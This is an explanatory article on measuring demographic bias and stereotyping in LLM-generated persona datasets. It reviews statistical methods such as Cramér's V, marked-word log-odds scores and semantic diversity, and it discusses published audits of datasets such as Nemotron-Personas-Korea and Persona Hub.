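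A model's harmful associations also depend on the language of the prompt. About half appeared in no more than two of the ten languages, so an English-only audit like the one by Cao and colleagues would miss many of them in a multilingual dataset.

### Merging categories can hide or create an association

Suppose every nurse in a dataset is a woman and every doctor is a man, in equal numbers. If the auditor merges both jobs into "healthcare", the category is half female and the association between job and gender disappears. Cao and colleagues kept the original labels so they could examine the jobs within each category. In all 12 models, between 86% and 100% of the nurses were women.

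They also used GPT-5, one of the audited models, to merge the labels. How it groups ethnicities or jobs can affect every score, including its own. Mapping labels rather than whole personas gives some protection, because "engineer" ends up in the same category whoever holds the job. Human checks can catch obvious mistakes, but there are often several reasonable ways to group labels. An auditor could repeat the calculation with a different grouping to see whether the results hold.

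Extracting attributes from stories carries a different risk, because the extracting model is given the whole character and may fill in an attribute from a stereotype. Le Jeune and colleagues instructed their three extracting models to answer "unknown" without clear evidence. They then checked 30 English and French stories by hand, a small sample for a dataset in ten languages. The extracted value contradicted the human one in 4.8% of cases overall and in 13% for professional field.

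### Zero is not realism

Traits are also correlated in real populations, so a V of zero may mean that a dataset is wrong. In *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, Bae (2026) audited Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a dataset of a million Korean personas from NVIDIA. The dataset matched official statistics for individual attributes but not for three combinations of attributes. For example, the combinations of field of study and occupation differed greatly from the figures for real graduates.

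*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that this audit examined combinations NVIDIA had documented as independent. NVIDIA said it made such assumptions partly because public data was limited. If field of study has no connection to occupation in the personas, a medical graduate is no more likely to be a doctor than a history graduate is, so V would be near zero and the persona audit would report low bias.

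If official figures exist for a combination of traits, an auditor can compute V for the real population too. The auditor also has to compare the individual cells, because V measures how strong an association is, not its direction. If there are no official figures, someone has to judge which associations are a problem.

Le Jeune and colleagues asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether each association found in the study reinforced a harmful stereotype and, separately, whether it was common in real life. The raters judged the association between being a teenager and being a student to be harmless and true. They judged the association between working in finance and being Jewish, which 12 models produced, to be harmful and untrue. They judged the association between low income and basic education, which all 23 models produced, to be harmful but true. These answers are beliefs about the population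 rather than measurements of it, and about 90% of the raters were White.

The evidence that higher scores in the persona audit mean greater harm is weaker. Cao and colleagues showed nine people charts of occupations by gender for GPT-5 mini, which scored 1.134, and GPT-5 nano, which scored 0.779. All nine rated GPT-5 mini's chart one level worse than GPT-5 nano's on a four-level scale. But their instructions were to look for clustering, which is largely what V measures, so their agreement mainly shows that people can see the difference in a chart.

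## Measuring how people are described

Cramér's V can show that the Filipino nurses in a dataset rarely hold senior posts, but not that their descriptions repeatedly include the word "gentle". To measure how people are described, an auditor has to compare the wording. In the table of ten nurses, "devoted" appears twice in the descriptions of the four Filipino nurses and never in those of the other six. The auditor has to check, for every word in the dataset, whether chance could explain a difference like this.

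Marked words are those that appear significantly more often in descriptions of one group than in descriptions of a reference group. *Marked Personas* used a statistic from political science to find these words in personas written by language models.

### From word counts to marked words

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, looked for the words that best separated Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches about abortion. Two obvious calculations failed. Subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's put "to" and "the" near the top, because the rates of very common words vary the most by chance. Dividing one rate by the other ranked obscure words highly, such as "bankruptcy", which only one party had used.

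Their solution starts by adding the same background counts to both groups. These act as a Dirichlet prior, a standard starting assumption about word frequencies, and pull both groups towards the background rate. The difference between the groups is then

δ = ln[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − ln[(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

Here y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the groups' total word counts. The background text contains the word α times and has α₀ words in all. Each fraction is the odds of the word, so δ is a difference in log-odds. Dividing it by its approximate standard error gives a z-score:

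z = δ / √(1 / (y₁ + α) + 1 / (y₂ + α))

A word counts as marked if z is above 1.96. Suppose "resilient" appears 40 times in 10,000 words about Black women and 5 times in 10,000 words about White men. With the two texts pooled as the background, α is 45 and α₀ is 20,000:

δ = ln(85 / 29,915) − ln(50 / 29,950) = 0.53

z = 0.53 / √(1/85 + 1/50) = 2.98

The first group's texts use "resilient" eight times as often, but after smoothing the odds are only 1.7 times as high, which is still enough for the word to count as marked. The same calculation gives "devoted" in the nurses' table a z of about 1, well below the threshold. If "the" appeared 620 times in one text and 580 in the other, the raw difference would be larger than for "resilient", but z would be only 0.7.

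The choice of background affects which words are marked. If the background were ten times as large, with "resilient" at the same rate, z would fall to 1.1 and the word would no longer be marked. The formula also treats every word as an independent draw, although a text that mentions a headscarf once is likely to mention it again. Forty uses across forty personas are better evidence than forty uses in five, so it helps to count the personas that contain a word as well as its uses.

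### The words that marked each group

For *Marked Personas*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 2,700 self-descriptions in response to prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered five ethnic groups and three genders in every combination. White personas and men were the reference groups. For a combined group such as Black women, a word counted as distinctive only if it appeared significantly more often than in both reference groups.

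Besides group names and pronouns, the resulting lists included "strength", "resilience" and "community" for Black personas, and "almond-shaped", "silky" and "delicate" for Asian personas. Middle Eastern personas had "headscarf" and "religious", while non-binary personas had "norms" and "expectations". The words for Latina women included "curvaceous" and "rhythm", which did not appear in the displayed lists for Latino personas or for women in general. White personas had "blonde" and "freckles", and men had "jawline" and "jeans".

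A high z-score shows that a word is distinctive, not that it is harmful. "Braids" for Black women and "freckles" for White personas are both physical details. The case against "petite" and "delicate" for Asian women rests on research showing that Western media often portray Asian women as exotic and submissive. An auditor therefore needs outside knowledge to interpret the list, and two auditors may disagree about some of the words.

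The alternative is to count matches against a published list of stereotypes, but this can mislead too. GPT-3.5's White personas contained more words from a list of stereotypes about Black people than its Black personas did. The list included "tall" and "athletic", which the model also used for White men.

### Why praise can stereotype

Almost all these descriptions are friendly. VADER, a tool that rates the sentiment of text from −1 to 1, gave the GPT-4 personas an average of 0.83 and the GPT-3.5 personas 0.93. The marked words alone averaged 0.05, close to neutral, and none was negative. Sentiment scores measure how positive a text is, so they can miss stereotypes that depend on which group gets which compliment, as in the nurses' table. Toxicity filters, which detect hostile language, can miss them too.

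*Marked Personas* argues that such compliments can do harm by reducing a varied group to a few traits. Praising people's resilience can also make hardship seem normal, even though others could change the conditions they are coping with. The words "resilient" and "resilience" appeared mainly in descriptions of Black women and other women of colour. Research cited in the paper links the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress, poorer health and suicidal behaviour. That research concerns a social expectation, and nobody has shown that reading generated personas has the same effects.

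Praise meant to counter a stereotype can also repeat it. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was a marked word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Praising only women for independence suggests that independent women are unusual. Developers may have unintentionally encouraged this tone. One published OpenAI rating guide asked whether an answer denigrated a protected class, and a compliment would pass that test.

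Many people are proud of their heritage, though, and a dataset that never mentioned it would misrepresent them. The objection is that the models may use the word "heritage" far more often than people do. To test that, an auditor needs people's own descriptions of themselves.

### How people describe themselves

For a direct comparison, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues recruited 141 people for *A Tale of Two Identities* (2025), in a sample meant to reflect American diversity in race and gender. Participants described themselves, their goals, their defining traits, an average day, their values and their skills. The team removed 15 participants whose answers an AI-text detector had flagged, leaving 126 participants and 756 answers.

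GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V2.5 then answered the same questions as fictional counterparts of the 126 participants. The prompts had four levels of detail: race alone; race and age; race, age and gender; or a full profile with occupation, nationality and relationship status. Each model played every participant at each level, producing 1,512 personas and 9,072 answers in total.

One participant, a Black woman in her early fifties who managed engineering projects, wrote about her five children, her volunteering and her weak immune system. Given her full profile, GPT-4o wrote about the resilience she had needed as the only woman and person of colour in the room.

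The team calculated marked words for the models' texts and the people's texts, with White personas as the reference and counts from the whole corpus as the prior. These are selections from the ten top words for each group:

| Group | Models' texts | People's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Atlanta, resilience, justice, uplift, jazz | skills, analytical, career, tech, friendly |
| American Indian | ancestor, land, traditions, elders, wisdom | learn, helping, business, festival, native |
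| Asian | parents, heritage, immigrant, San Francisco, kimchi | math, patient, anime, student, games |
| Hispanic | abuela (grandmother), salsa, roots, arroz (rice), heritage | technical, science, God, design, freedom |
| White | Midwest, hiking, honesty, town, husband | husband, home, southern, house, son |

Some of the words people used, such as "math" and "anime" for Asian participants, would look like stereotypes if a model had written them. Each of these groups has only 21 to 28 people, so a single anime fan could put "anime" on the list. This makes the human lists weak evidence of what each group writes about, but they suggest that ancestry and cultural tradition are much less prominent in people's own accounts than in the models'.

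The White list also suggests a stereotype, that of a person from a small Midwestern town. When the prompt also gave age and gender, the list included "coffee" and "beer" as well as "hiking". But these words concern places and pastimes, while those on the other groups' lists mostly concern descent and culture.

Adding detail to the prompt helped White personas most. With full profiles, the marked words for White personas included "bakery", "clients", "advisor" and "editor". Those for Asian personas gained a few work-related terms, such as "physicians", but still included "parent" and "Korean". Those for American Indian personas still included "ancestor", "land" and "elders".

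The team also measured sentiment, with VADER and with a neural model called RoBERTa, and semantic diversity, which is how much the texts within a group differ in meaning. For diversity, they converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then averaged the distance between all pairs of texts in the group:

diversity = average of (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)) over all pairs of texts i and j

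The cosine is 1 for two texts with the same meaning, so a group of identical texts has a diversity of zero. In the table, the sentiment scores cover all four levels of detail, but the diversity scores cover only the prompts that specified race and nothing else.

| Group | VADER: models | VADER: people | RoBERTa: models | RoBERTa: people | Diversity: models | Diversity: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
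| Black | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 1.388 | 1.878 |
| American Indian | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 1.101 | 1.905 |
| Asian | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 1.110 | 1.857 |
| Hispanic | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 1.190 | 1.974 |
| White | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.684 | 1.917 |

An average of this kind can't be much above 1, so the published diversity scores must be on a different scale, probably one that doubles the values. If they are doubled, the average similarity between two American Indian personas was 0.45, compared with 0.16 for White personas and at most 0.07 for real people of any group. The order of the groups is the same on either scale.

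Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also report a "novelty" score, which was 0.334 for American Indian personas and 0.060 for White ones. They interpret it as a sign of exaggerated differences between groups, but the formula only compares the spread of texts within a group with the spread in the whole corpus. A group with unusually similar texts gets a high score, so novelty is largely another measure of the same uniformity.

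### What the White personas control for

The models and the people had different tasks. The models' prompt stated the persona's race and added "Your post must reflect your persona strongly." When race was the only attribute given, the post had nothing else to reflect. People had ticked a box for their race earlier in the survey, but they were not asked to write about it.

Other differences also widened the gap between models and people. Every race-only prompt for a given group and question was the same, while the participants differed in age, work and family. The AI-text detector removed the people whose prose most resembled a model's. Participants were supposed to write at least 500 words for each question, all within 30 minutes, which would require about 100 words a minute without a pause, so many probably wrote much less. VADER adds up the scores of individual words before compressing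 the total, so a longer cheerful text tends to score higher.

The models also write more ornately than people do. On a scale that combines rare words with variety of meaning within a text, the models' race-only personas scored 0.84 to 0.89, while text written by people scored 0.40 to 0.43. A reader who dislikes a phrase like "the vibrant tapestry of my heritage" may be mistaking ornate prose for a stereotype.

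The White personas help separate these effects from the effect of race, because the same models wrote them under the same instruction and from equally repetitive prompts. They were nearly as ornate as the others, at 0.84. Their VADER sentiment score was 0.91, compared with 0.92 to 0.95 for the other groups, so the positive tone is mostly common to all the personas. Sentiment appears more inflated for Hispanic than for White personas mainly because Hispanic participants wrote less positively than White ones. This weakens the team's claim that the inflation is especially pronounced for some minorities.

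The diversity result holds up better. White personas scored 0.23 lower on diversity than White participants, which can serve as an estimate of the general difference between models and people. Subtracting it from the 0.80 gap between American Indian personas and participants leaves 0.57, and the same subtraction leaves 0.26 for Black personas. The models wrote more uniform texts about these groups than about White people, and neither ornate prose nor the repeated prompt can easily explain this difference.

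Comparing other personas with White ones doesn't rule out that the instruction to reflect a persona strongly affected some groups more than others. Given that instruction, a model may write much more about being American Indian than about being White. Running the prompts again without the instruction would show how much it contributed. *Marked Personas* partly addresses the problem by comparing the models' texts with ones from an earlier study, in which people described themselves as an imagined Black or White person. The models' texts still contained more words from the stereotype lists than the people's. Those lists are crude, but the result suggests that naming a race in the prompt is not the whole explanation.

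### When the persona crowds out the topic

Some identity words are appropriate, since a persona should draw on different experiences when asked about discrimination than when asked about software. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) therefore measures whether a persona's identity displaces the topic. When GPT-4 wrote forum posts about computers and electronics as a "person", it kept to the topic, but as a non-binary person it wrote about issues of identity.

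They call such a text a caricature and test for it with two measures. The first, *individuation*, is how accurately a classifier can tell the persona's texts from those of an unspecified "person" on the same topic. They trained the classifier on the texts' embeddings and measured its accuracy on new texts. With equal numbers of both kinds, guessing gives 0.5. A high score doesn't establish caricature on its own, because people with different experiences may well give distinguishable answers.

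*Exaggeration* is how far the text has moved from the topic towards the model's generic picture of the group. To measure it, they generated two comparison sets:

- texts about the topic with no persona specified, such as a person's post about computers
- texts by the persona with no topic specified, such as a non-binary person's post about nothing in particular

They found the words that distinguish these sets with the z-score that *Marked Personas* uses. Subtracting the average embedding of the topic words from that of the persona words gives an axis V, which runs from the topic to the persona. If S is the set of texts under test, T the topic-only set and P the persona-only set, then

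exaggeration = (cos(S, V) − cos(T, V)) / (cos(P, V) − cos(T, V))

Each cosine is an average over the texts in a set. The exaggeration score is 0 if the tested texts are as close to the axis as the topic-only texts, and 1 if they are as close as the persona-only texts. For example, if the cosines were −0.2 for the topic-only set, 0.3 for the persona-only set and 0.1 for the tested set, the score would be (0.1 − (−0.2)) / (0.3 − (−0.2)) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

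Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas, with 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic. Every persona had an average individuation score above 0.5. In simulated interviews, all of them scored above 0.95, because each persona's answers varied so little that they were easy to tell apart. This made individuation useless for comparing groups, so the researchers compared exaggeration instead. In forum posts, exaggeration was highest for the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. "Man" and "woman" had some of the lowest scores.

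Exaggeration was high for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health or relationships, and fell as the topic became more specific. A developer could therefore reduce caricature by replacing "health" with a concrete question, but other stereotypes might remain. Exaggeration scores for women were low, yet texts by the "woman" persona included a delighted review of a new vacuum cleaner, and other personas did not write about housework. The measure detects when a persona's identity displaces the topic, but it can miss stereotypes in how the persona discusses the topic.

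### Milder findings

Studies in which people rated personas have reached more favourable conclusions. Salminen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Deus Ex Machina and Personas from Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write 450 personas of people addicted to alcohol, opioids, gambling, online shopping or social media. Four members of the team rated the personas, and five public health professionals, who did not know that a model had written them, rated a sample of 30. On average, the professionals rated how stereotypical the personas seemed at 2.98 out of 7, below the midpoint of 4, and the team members' ratings were lower still.

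The topic of the prompts may explain part of the difference from *Marked Personas*. The prompts were about addiction and did not mention race, and only eight of the 450 descriptions referred to physical appearance. In *Marked Personas*, models asked to describe themselves as an Asian woman wrote at length about eyes and hair.

The ratings also applied only to individual personas, but Salminen and colleagues found skews in the set as a whole. A tool that infers nationality from names classified 85.6% of the personas as American, although the prompts did not specify a country. Male personas were more likely to be construction workers or software developers, and female ones were more likely to be nurses or event planners.

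Readers can judge model-written personas more harshly when they compare them with human-written ones. In *The Impostor is Among Us*, Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025) showed participants ten personas written by a model and ten by specialists in human-computer interaction who had little experience of writing personas. Participants could tell the two sets apart, and found the model's personas clearer and more informative, but also more positive and more stereotypical. The sample of twenty personas was small, and the results might have differed with experienced persona writers. Personas that readers rate as low in stereotyping on an absolute scale can still be more stereotypical than human-written ones.

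In *When AI Writes Personas*, Sethi, Salminen and colleagues (2025) analysed 600 personas with eleven measures of lexical diversity, the variety of words within a text. The simplest is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number. A description of a farmer with a drinking problem scored 0.59, partly because it kept repeating "farm", while one of a student addicted to opioids scored 0.82. In the 450 personas they tested for demographic differences, they found no meaningful relationship between these measures and age, gender or country, but they did not test race.

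This is compatible with the finding that personas of some groups are too similar, because lexical diversity compares the words within one text, while semantic diversity compares the meanings of different texts. If a model wrote the same description, with a varied vocabulary, for a hundred American Indian personas, each would have high lexical diversity, but the group would have no semantic diversity. A stereotyped description can also have high lexical diversity, because different words, such as "vibrant", "passionate" and "rhythmic", can express the same stereotype. Sethi and colleagues caution that finding no relationship does not show the absence of bias.

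### Personas of people with Down syndrome

Research on portrayal has focused on race and gender, but positive stereotypes also affect disabled people. People with Down syndrome, especially children, are often described as friendly, affectionate and cheerful. These descriptions make it easy to overlook that they can also be bored, ambitious or in a bad mood. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which such positive views coexist with reluctance to have children with Down syndrome in ordinary classrooms.

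The team studied Persona-L, a system in which designers create a persona with Down syndrome and then chat with it. The system draws on published accounts of real experiences and presents abilities alongside difficulties. The team added a detector that checks each sentence the model writes, highlights possible stereotypes about gender, professions or Down syndrome, and displays an explanation.

In tests the detector classified 82% of sentences correctly. For Down syndrome stereotypes it scored 99% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, but the test set contained only 34 such sentences. The team had written 30 examples and used GPT-4 to expand them into 500 more, so the training and test sentences probably resembled each other closely. The score doesn't show how well the detector would recognise a stereotype phrased in a new way. The detector also examines one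 sentence at a time, so it could miss that nearly every persona in a collection is described as affectionate.

Wu and colleagues then interviewed ten caregivers and professionals. The interviews showed that stereotypes about Down syndrome are hard to define and can arise from the model's tone or the interface's design as well as from the content. A persona could have a job and opinions of its own and still speak in a childlike voice. The interviewees could draw on long experience, but people with Down syndrome might judge the personas differently.

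The marked words method could complement such interviews. An auditor could compare these personas with otherwise identical ones that mention no disability, to see whether "affectionate" is notably more common in the first set. People who know the condition, especially those who have it, would then have to judge which of the distinctive words are accurate and which reduce people with the condition to a type.

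## Auditing a finished dataset and the errors an audit can make

The occupational audit by van der Linden and colleagues and the brainstorming audit by Cao and colleagues both tested models. The researchers chose a prompt, asked for new personas and counted the results. A developer who downloads a finished dataset may not know the prompts, several models may have contributed, and the builders may have rejected some records. The personas are often free text, with no field for gender or ethnicity. But the developer can audit the same records that will be used for training or simulation.

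### Why testing the model is not enough

If standard bias benchmarks predicted how a model writes personas, a developer could pick a generating model with a good score and skip the audit. Lum and colleagues tested this by comparing benchmarks with realistic writing tasks in seven models from the Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM families. In one benchmark, a model read that a physician hired a secretary "because he was overwhelmed with clients" and had to say who "he" was, then did the same with "she". Another benchmark compared the probabilities of male and female words after phrases such as "accountant is". For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories, user personas and exercises for English learners about people in 40 occupations.

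The team measured how closely the results followed gender stereotypes, how far they were from an even split, and how far they leaned towards men overall. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on every benchmark. But in the realistic tasks it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, and in none of the three that involved personas. A size picked at random would be the least biased in three of the nine on average. Three sizes of one old model are a small sample, though the Flan-PaLM results were similar. The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results, so a low bias score for stories is weak evidence of low bias in personas.

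The wording of the prompt matters too. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* compares nine ways of assigning a persona to five open models. Each prompt addressed the model directly ("You are..."), asked it to think of someone, or continued an interview. It gave the person's identity as a plain description ("a Hispanic woman"), as labelled categories, or through a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). The models described themselves as members of 15 groups defined by race and gender.

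Interviews and surnames produced the fewest marked words in all five models. The effect on language was larger. When the prompt asked Gemma 3 to think of a Hispanic person, 69.5% of the self-descriptions were mainly in a language other than English, compared with none in the interview format. Answers to opinion surveys improved less, as the interview format reduced the best model's average distance from real answers from 0.14 to 0.12, compared with 0.25 for random answers.

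Fewer marked words may also mean that the model missed the demographic cue. Some surnames common among Black Americans led models to describe French people, such as a Mr. Jeanbaptiste from Paris. One model can produce quite different datasets depending on the prompt, so an auditor who doesn't know the prompt has to examine the dataset itself.

### Audits of Nemotron-Personas and Persona Hub

Few audits of released persona datasets seem to exist. The most thorough is Bae's audit of Nemotron-Personas-Korea. NVIDIA's documentation for the dataset states that sex, income, education and field of study influence a persona's occupation without interactions. Bae calculated Cramér's V for several combinations of attributes in both the personas and official Korean sources, and flagged any combination whose value in the personas was less than 0.7 times the official value.

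| Attributes | V in the personas | V in the reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and occupation | 0.209 | 0.362 | Flagged, but depends on how jobs are classified |
| Field of study and occupation | 0.080 | 0.236 | Flagged |
| Sex, age and military service | 0.080 | 0.224 | Flagged |
| Sex, age and labour force membership | 0.420 | 0.386 | Passed |
| Sex, birth year and first name | 0.205 | 0.183 | Passed |
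| Sex and marital status | 0.192 | 0.168 | Passed |

The references for names and military service are less direct than the others because Bae derived them from known rules and rates instead of a full table.

The dataset makes Korean working life look more equal between men and women than it is. Women are 40% of its managers and 29% of its machine operators, compared with 19% and 10% in the official figures. They are 41% of its clerical workers, compared with 53% officially. This is the reverse of an exaggerated stereotype, and it might be welcome in a chatbot's training data but not in a simulated survey about discrimination at work. The low share of men in the military is harder to justify for any use. About 1% of the male personas aged 19 to 25 are on active duty, but because of conscription the real share among men aged 19 to 22 is 26% to 29%.

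A dataset can also pass a check despite containing errors. The personas passed the labour force check, even though 61% of male personas under 30 were in the labour force, compared with 45% of real men of that age.

Bae also ran the occupation check on six other national datasets in the Nemotron family. In the American one, women are about half of the construction labourers, compared with about 4% in reality. The French dataset had no flags, but it has only eight job titles, which Bae compared in six broad groups. Using six groups for the Korean dataset as well cut its flags from four to two, so a coarse classification can make a dataset look better.

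The flattened gender differences could come from NVIDIA's design, the training of the model that wrote the text, or the software's default settings. Bae could not determine which from the records alone. NVIDIA has since released the full pipeline, according to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), so an auditor may now be able to change one component at a time.

*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* examines sex, age and province in the same Korean dataset. Its measure is the total variation distance, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the official share and the dataset's share of category i:

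TVD = ½ Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ|

The smallest share of records that would have to change category for the two distributions to match was 1.81% against the population register for April 2026, but only 0.56% against the 2024 census of Korean nationals. People aged 70 and over were 1.13 percentage points short against the April 2026 register, but the shortfall almost disappeared against the register for January 2025. Korea's population had aged between those dates, so an auditor with only the latest figures might have wrongly concluded that the model neglects old people. The dataset still has too few old people for anyone who wants to simulate the country in 2026.

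Persona Hub is much harder to audit because its personas are free text. Bae searched a million of them for clear statements of both sex and one of four occupations, and found 1,591, or 0.16%. In these, V between sex and occupation was 0.208, compared with 0.594 in American census data. Women were overrepresented among software developers and underrepresented among teachers. These personas may differ from the other 99.84%, so the results are very weak evidence about Persona Hub as a whole.

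*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison of six public collections, including Persona Hub and a Nemotron set. Three models answered a personality questionnaire as 5,000 personas from each collection, and their answers were compared with those of a million people. The personas brought the models' answers much closer to the human ones, but no collection matched them. On an average of four distance measures, where zero is a perfect match, the collections scored between 0.38 and 0.47, while the models without personas scored 0.92 even at their most varied setting. The comparison tests the personas and the answering models together, and it doesn't measure stereotypes.

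### An audit step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to use a released set of free-text personas to simulate a survey of nurses in an imaginary city, where one nurse in ten is a man and four in ten are of Filipino origin. Many of the personas give neither gender nor origin, such as "A ward nurse who runs marathons and is studying for a specialist exam." The numbers in this example are invented.

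1. Write down the use and the population before looking at the data. Here the use is a simulated survey, and the population is the city's working nurses this year. An audit of training data for a patient chatbot would need a different population.

2. Draw a random sample, say 1,000 nurses. Don't take the first 1,000, because the file may be sorted. Remove records that don't describe one person. The researchers behind *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) found that some entries in Persona Hub describe groups or institutions.

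3. Extract the attributes with a language model, allowing "not stated" as an answer. The first pass finds 660 women, 60 men and 280 nurses of unstated gender.

4. Check the extraction by hand. Two people read 200 of the records without seeing the model's labels. They find no sign of gender in 80 of them, but the model labelled 24 of those as women, apparently because they were nurses. The researcher now requires the model to quote the words that support each label, and the second pass finds 540 women, 60 men and 400 unstated. A new batch should confirm the improvement. It should include extra records labelled as men, since a random 200 would contain only about 12.

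5. Choose a measure for each level. For composition, use each group's share, with entropy to show how concentrated the groups are. For association, use the bias-corrected Cramér's V and look at the individual cells. For portrayal, use the log-odds score that identifies marked words, after deleting words that merely name the group.

6. Set a baseline for each measure. The city's staff records serve for gender and origin. Seniority and origin are unrelated in this city, so independence and realism give the same baseline. For portrayal, ask some of the city's nurses to describe themselves.

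7. Correct for multiple tests. If the researcher tests 2,000 words and counts every z-score above 1.96, about 50 will pass by chance for each group. Dividing the error rate by the number of tests, known as the Bonferroni correction, raises the threshold to about 4.2. Controlling the expected share of false findings is less strict and usually suits a long word list better.

8. Report the uncertainty and the size of each difference. Of the 600 nurses with a stated gender, 10% are men, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 13%. That looks like a perfect match with the city.

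Significance tests become less useful as the dataset grows. In Bae's audit, every Korean province differed significantly from the official figures, although the average difference was only 0.06 percentage points. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* uses a better measure for large datasets, comparing the dataset's distance from the official distribution with the distance chance alone would produce. Across 10,000 random samples of a million records each, drawn from the official distribution, the average distance was 0.51%. The dataset's distance was 1.81%, about three and a half times what a perfect generator would give.

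### Unstated attributes are not missing at random

The match in the last step depends on ignoring the 400 unlabelled nurses, which is justified only if their genders split like those of the other 600. Statisticians call this assumption missing at random. It is unlikely to hold here, because writers mention gender more often when it is unexpected, as with a "male nurse". The share of men is only 6% if readers take all the unlabelled nurses to be women, and would be 46% if they were all men. This range is far wider than the sampling error.

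Counts of origin can be even more misleading. Suppose the text describes 200 of the 1,000 nurses as Filipino and 40 as European, and gives no origin for the other 760. Among the labelled nurses, 83% are Filipino, about twice the city's share. If the audit assumes that the unlabelled nurses are all European, the figure is 20%, half the city's share. The dataset can therefore appear to have far too many or far too few Filipino nurses, depending on how the audit treats the unlabelled ones.

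The auditor should therefore report "not stated" as a separate category and show the results under each plausible assumption. The researcher could then test what happens to these personas in use by having the survey model write a short conversation for each of 100 unlabelled nurses and counting the pronouns.

Discarding such records is common. Lum and colleagues dropped generated texts that contained no gendered pronouns, so their method would judge a model that often avoids gender only on the texts where it used those pronouns.

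*Anamnesis* (2026), a platform for simulating surveys, stores probabilities for each demographic category instead of a single label for 34,907 free-text life stories, so one story can count partly towards several groups. This avoids false certainty, but a language model estimates the probabilities. Where a story leaves out a detail, the model may guess it from the same stereotypes that an auditor is looking for.

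### Inferring ethnicity from names

Many personas have a name but no stated ethnicity. Software that guesses ethnicity from names is easy to run, but it makes many errors, and more for some groups than for others. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) cites research in which tools for inferring gender and race had overall error rates between 4.6% and 86%, and up to 100% for some subgroups. Research cited in *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) found that gender errors were 3.5 times as common for women as for men, and that errors about race were most common for Black and Filipino scholars. An audit of the nurses' dataset that used such software would be affected by one of these known weaknesses.

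Name changes at marriage add another error. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) reports that surnames identify Asian and Hispanic women less accurately than men of the same groups. The study classified the same women by their maiden and current names, and found that married names accounted for much of the difference. An audit that infers race from surnames would probably count a Filipino nurse who took the name Carter as European.

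Researchers can measure these errors among real people by asking them how they identify, but they can't ask an invented person. Auditors can establish only what the text states or what readers infer from it, and should say which of the two they counted. A tool that recognises only the most typically Filipino names could also distort the finding, because the personas it labels Filipino may look more alike than the Filipino personas in the dataset really are.

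### Judges from the same family

Auditors often use a language model to extract attributes or judge whether a description is stereotyped. If this model is from the same family as the one that generated the personas, it may share that model's defaults and so treat them as normal. Research cited by Bae shows that models also tend to favour their own output.

Bae's own audit shows that using several judges doesn't fully solve this. Bae had Claude, Gemini and the Korean model HyperCLOVA X check 757 of the 2,120 job titles that an automatic rule had sorted into official classes. The three models' classifications agreed closely, at 0.84 to 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Bae treated Gemini's agreement with Claude cautiously because Google also makes Gemma 4, which wrote the Korean personas' text. When Bae reviewed the titles by hand, Claude and Gemini matched the review only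 76% of the time, about as often as the rule did (75%). All the automatic methods put building guards (28,754 personas) among service workers, while the official classification counts them as unskilled labour.

The difference changed whether the dataset passed. With the automatic rule, the association between sex and occupation was 0.58 times the official one, below the cut-off of 0.7. With the reviewed titles it was 0.71 or 0.73, depending on how Bae treated the remaining titles, so the dataset passed. The association was weaker than the official one in every version, so that finding is secure, but whether the dataset passes depends on the version used. Bae was the only reviewer and could see the automatic labels, so a second reviewer who couldn't see them would make the check stronger.

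### Groups that official statistics do not count

An audit can check only the groups that its baseline covers. Like the American labour figures, the opinion surveys used in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* have gaps. They left out non-binary and Middle Eastern people, among others, so the researchers could compare only 8 of their 15 groups with real answers. Self-descriptions of non-binary personas were among the most uniform in the study, so the surveys omitted a group that was portrayed especially poorly.

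Official figures can also exclude people by legal status. The Korean population register omits foreign residents, who included 1.9 million adults in the 2024 census, about 4% of the adult population. A dataset with no foreign residents could match the register perfectly. The figures Bae used for Singapore exclude foreign domestic workers, so they can't show whether a model stereotypes these workers.

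Removing these personas to make the table fit would hide the problem. An auditor can still count them, compare their jobs and descriptions with those of other groups, and look for surveys by organisations that work with the people they represent.

### What builders should document

Batzner and colleagues considered comparing persona datasets directly, but many of the 63 studies they reviewed had not released enough data. Some published only a few example personas, and others released incomplete scripts. A third of the studies reused an existing dataset unchanged, and only 35% discussed representativeness, so a skew in a popular dataset can spread through the research unnoticed.

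The team drew up a checklist with six parts:

- *Application* covers the task and the setting for which the personas are meant.
- *Population* covers whom they represent and which demographic attributes they include.
- *Data source* covers where the personas came from and how the builders made or modified them.
- *Ecological validity* covers whether the personas reflect the relevant users, rest on real data and appear in realistic interactions.
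- *Reproducibility* covers whether the code, the full dataset and adequate documentation are available.
- *Generalisability* covers comparisons with other methods and groups, as well as funding, limitations and the authors' own backgrounds.

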